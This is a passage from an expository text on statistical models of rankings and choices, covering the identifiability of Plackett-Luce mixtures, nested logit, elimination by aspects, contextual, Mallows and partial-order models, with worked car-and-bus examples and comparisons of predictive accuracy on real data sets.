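Such doubles are often rare in larger problems. A model is generically identifiable if they make up a negligible fraction of all possible worths, as a line makes up none of the area of a square. Zhao and colleagues prove this for n ≥ 6 items and up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten items, that allows 24 groups.

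Incomplete rankings can make the groups harder to identify. For two groups and at least four items, Zhao and Xia prove the following:

| Data available | Are two groups always identifiable? |
|---|---|
| All paired comparisons | No |
| Top-2 rankings | No |
| Rankings of every set of two or three items | No |
| Choices from every set of two or three items | No |
| Top-2 rankings and all paired comparisons | Yes |
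| Top-3 rankings | Yes |
| Choices from every set of two, three or four items | Yes |
| Rankings of every set of four items | Yes |

Choices can replace rankings here because the subtraction Yellott used for three items gives ranking probabilities from choice probabilities. With four items, A, B, C and D, the probability of the top-2 ranking "A, B" is the probability that B is chosen from B, C and D minus the probability that B is chosen from all four.

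Paired data can still be useful despite the negative results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that mixtures of two Bradley-Terry models are generically identifiable, meaning identifiable apart from rare exceptions, when there are enough items. Four jams are too few, because they give only six win probabilities and a two-group mixture has seven unknowns. Even with enough items, an analyst may need a great deal of data when the true worths are close to one of the exceptions.

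The same questions arise in training chatbots. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses Plackett-Luce mixtures to represent several objectives, and studies whether rankings of answers determine each group's scores. It does not study whether the rankings determine the neural network's parameters, because different parameters can produce identical scores.

### Models for similar items

The simplest model for similar items is the nested logit, in which the analyst sorts the items into groups called nests, such as "car" and "bus". The probability of choosing item i is

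P(i | S) = w(i)/T × T^λ / (sum of the corresponding powers for all the nests on offer),

where T is the total worth of the available items in i's nest. The first factor is Luce's rule within the nest. The second is the probability of choosing that nest, and its exponent λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a nest gains from having more items. If λ is 1 for every nest, the formula reduces to Luce's rule. If λ is close to 0, a nest of ten identical buses attracts hardly more people than a nest of one.

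Suppose the car and the two buses each have a worth of 1. The car then gets half the choices against one bus, for any λ. Against both buses, its share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is one third when λ is 1 and approaches one half as λ approaches 0.

The nested logit is also a noisy-score model. The noise terms of two items in the same nest have correlation 1 − λ², so we can compare the model's predictions with those of the correlated normal noise that an earlier section used for the same commuters.

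| Correlation between the buses | Car's share, nested logit | Car's share, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable here, and the nested logit has a formula simple enough to evaluate on a pocket calculator. This model's main weakness is that the analyst must choose the nests, and each item can belong to only one. It therefore would not suit the earlier example of an airline that shares one destination with one rival and another destination with a second rival.

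Correlated normal scores don't need nests. The model is

P(i | S) = P(u(i) + e(i) is the largest such score in S),

where the noise terms e(i) are jointly normal and any two can have their own correlation. The probability is an integral with no simple formula, and its dimension grows with the number of items. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, describe Thurstone's version of this model as intractable, although analysts can use simulation when there are few items.

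In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed a third approach, elimination by aspects. Each item has a set of aspects, such as "runs on rails" or "costs under $2", and each aspect has a weight. A person picks an aspect at random in proportion to its weight, removes every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Only aspects that some but not all of the options have can matter, so

Under elimination by aspects, the probability of choosing option i from the set S is P(i | S) = [Σₐ v(a) × P(i | options in S with a)] / [Σ_b v(b)], where v(a) is the weight of aspect a. The numerator sums over i's aspects and the denominator over the aspects of all the options in S. Both sums leave out aspects that every option in S shares.

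If no two options share an aspect, the model reduces to Luce's rule. Suppose the car has one aspect with a weight of 1, while each bus has a weight of 0.5 for being a bus and 0.5 for its colour. The car still ties with either bus alone, but against both it has a 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 40 per cent, chance of being chosen.

All three models, like mixtures, give choice probabilities that match some fixed distribution over preference orders. They therefore satisfy regularity and can't reproduce cases where adding a decoy raises the target's share.

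A model that predicts choices well can give poor rankings if the analyst builds each ranking by applying the model repeatedly to the remaining options. With λ close to 0, the nested logit correctly gives the car half of the first choices. But if either bus is ranked first, repeated choice gives the car an even chance against the other bus, so the car falls between the buses in 25 per cent of rankings, when the correct figure is 0. The car also ranks above the blue bus 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when only those two are on offer. Sorting the options by one set of correlated scores avoids both errors, but the probability of a ranking is then no longer a simple product of choice probabilities.

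### Letting the other items change the worth

Seshadri and colleagues let every item raise or lower the appeal of every other. In their contextual repeated selection model, the judge ranks by repeated choice, and the probability of choosing item i from S is proportional to

exp(sum of u(i, k) over every other item k in S),

where u(i, k) is the effect of k's presence on i. Plackett-Luce is the special case in which each item lowers the appeal of all the others by the same amount, namely its own log-worth. A decoy effect is also possible, because the decoy can have a positive effect on the target and none on the competitor.

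The model can fit the car and bus rankings almost perfectly. Let the car's presence add 4.60 to each bus, let each bus take 5.29 from the other, and let the buses have no effect on the car:

- With all three on offer, the car scores 0 and each bus −0.69. The car gets half the choices and each bus a quarter.
- Once one bus has taken first place, the other bus scores 4.60 and the car 0, so the bus takes second place 99 per cent of the time.

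But the model then predicts that commuters offered the car and only one bus would also choose the bus 99 per cent of the time, when in fact half would choose the car. Complete rankings show the car against a single bus only after a commuter has ranked the other bus first, and those commuters are bus riders. The model treats their preference for the bus as an effect of the choice set. It would fit the complete rankings very well, so an analyst with no other data would not detect the error.

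### Central orders and partial orders

Some ranking models dispense with worths. The Mallows model has a central order and a single number θ for the spread around it:

P(order) is proportional to exp(−θ × number of pairs in the opposite order to the central one).

The Mallows model suits judges who are trying to reproduce a correct order. If the central order is A, B, C, D and each reversed pair halves the probability, the central order has a probability of 20.3 per cent, and swapping any two neighbours reduces it to 10.2 per cent. In Plackett-Luce with the usual worths, swapping C and D also halves the probability, but swapping A and B lowers it by only a seventh. The Mallows model can't represent two neighbours as nearly equal and two others as far apart.

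*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* goes further and lets some pairs have no order. Each item has several scores, and it ranks above another only if it scores higher on all of them. A judge's ranking is a random complete order that respects these relations, apart from occasional errors. With one suitably distributed score per item and no errors, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. Different groups of judges can have different partial orders, which vary around a shared one.

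Neither model is internally consistent, because the probability that one item ranks above another can depend on which other items are ranked. In a Mallows model where each reversal halves the probability, A ranks above C in 76 per cent of rankings of A, B and C, but in only 67 per cent when only A and C are ranked. In the partial-order model, if B is above C, C is above D, and A has no relation to any of them, A can take any of four positions and so ranks above B in a quarter of complete rankings. If a judge ranks only A and B, A ranks above B half the time.

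### The price

The table shows how many free parameters each model needs for ten items, and whether an analyst who doesn't know why a judge ranked only some items can still leave out the rest.

| Model | Free numbers for ten items | Can unranked items be left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 9 | Yes |
| Mixture of two groups | 19 | Yes |
| Nested logit with one nest of similar items | 10 | Yes, if judges sort noisy scores |
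| Correlated normal scores | 53 | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects, with no restrictions | 1,021 | Covers choices, not rankings |
| Mallows | 1, plus the central order | No |
| Contextual repeated selection | 89 | No |
| Partial orders | 10 for each score used | No |

If the answer is no, the analyst has to find out whether the judge saw only the listed items or ranked everything before the list was shortened. In the second case, *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* treats the missing positions as unknowns and samples them along with the rest of the model, so items that Plackett-Luce would drop stay in the calculation.

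The contextual model has n(n − 1) effects for n items, one of which only fixes the scale. That would be 7,482 effects for the 87 drivers in Hunter's NASCAR season. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by giving each item two short lists of r numbers and calculating every effect from those. This takes 2nr numbers, or 1,392 for the drivers if r is 8. The full model has a concave log-likelihood, like Plackett-Luce, but the reduced version does not. The full model also needs more data than Plackett-Luce. Its proven error bound grows with the seventh power of the number of items, while the bound for Plackett-Luce grows linearly. In simulations, the full model's error grew at a rate closer to the square of the number of items.

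Even a model with few parameters can be hard to fit. Finding the best central order for a Mallows model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fitting the partial-order model requires counting the complete orders that respect a partial order, and its exact versions timed out with 50 items. With 30 items, each step of the sampler took about a tenth of a second. At that speed, the three million steps used in the analyses of real preferences would take about three and a half days.

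### Do the richer models predict better?

Seshadri and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce and contextual repeated selection using five-fold cross-validation on each data set. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of a held-out ranking, so lower values are better. The contextual model here uses r = 8.

| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model | How many times as probable the contextual model makes a typical ranking |
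|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 2.2 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 2.2 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 1.6 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 2.5 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 11 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 33,000 |
| Collection of complete rankings (PREF-SOC) | 5.52 | 5.54 | 0.98 |
| Collection of incomplete rankings (PREF-SOI) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The NASCAR figure looks large because it covers all 42 choices in a race of 43 cars, but it amounts to about 28 per cent per choice. For sushi, random guessing among all orders of the ten items would score 15.1, so the contextual model improves on guessing by almost twice as much as Plackett-Luce does. On PREF-SOC, Plackett-Luce does as well as any version of the contextual model.

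In the elections, the contextual model predicted first choices about as well as Plackett-Luce, but it was better at predicting the places just below first. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank only one party's candidates, so a voter who has listed one candidate is likely to list another from the same party next. A mixture of party supporters would produce the same pattern and stay internally consistent, but the comparison did not include mixtures.

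It did include a Mallows model, which scored 22.23 on the sushi data. This can't be a fair measure of the model, because setting θ to zero, which makes every order equally probable, would have given a better score of 15.1. The poor result must come from the fitting procedure, and Seshadri and colleagues limit their claim to the model fitted in this way.

The evidence for partial orders needs similar care. In one data set, 46 listeners each made 30 comparisons between pairs of short sounds, and about 80 per cent of them gave some circular answers, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* compares models using WAIC, which estimates predictive fit from the same data used to fit the model. Lower values are better.

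| Model of the sound comparisons | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Partial orders with groups of listeners | 1,594 |
| Tossing a coin for every comparison | 1,913 |
| Mixture of three Plackett-Luce models | 2,047 |
| Mixture of three Mallows models | 3,182 |

The coin-toss value is 2 × 1,380 × ln 2. Both mixtures did worse than that, which suggests that they were poorly fitted or overfitted, so the gap between them and the partial-order model is weak evidence of how a well-fitted mixture would compare. The partial-order model's lead over coin tossing is more informative.

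In the other preference data set, 111 people in Ghana each ranked three of thirteen sweet potato varieties. Guessing would score 398, where lower is better. A single partial order scored 388, and the version with groups scored 314. Refitting with three fixed groups lowered the score to 236, but the same rankings had already been used to choose those groups, so this score is probably too optimistic. The fitted partial orders were also close to complete orders, and the fact that such a complex model still predicted better is described in the study as surprising. Because each person ranked only three varieties, a test on new participants would be more convincing.
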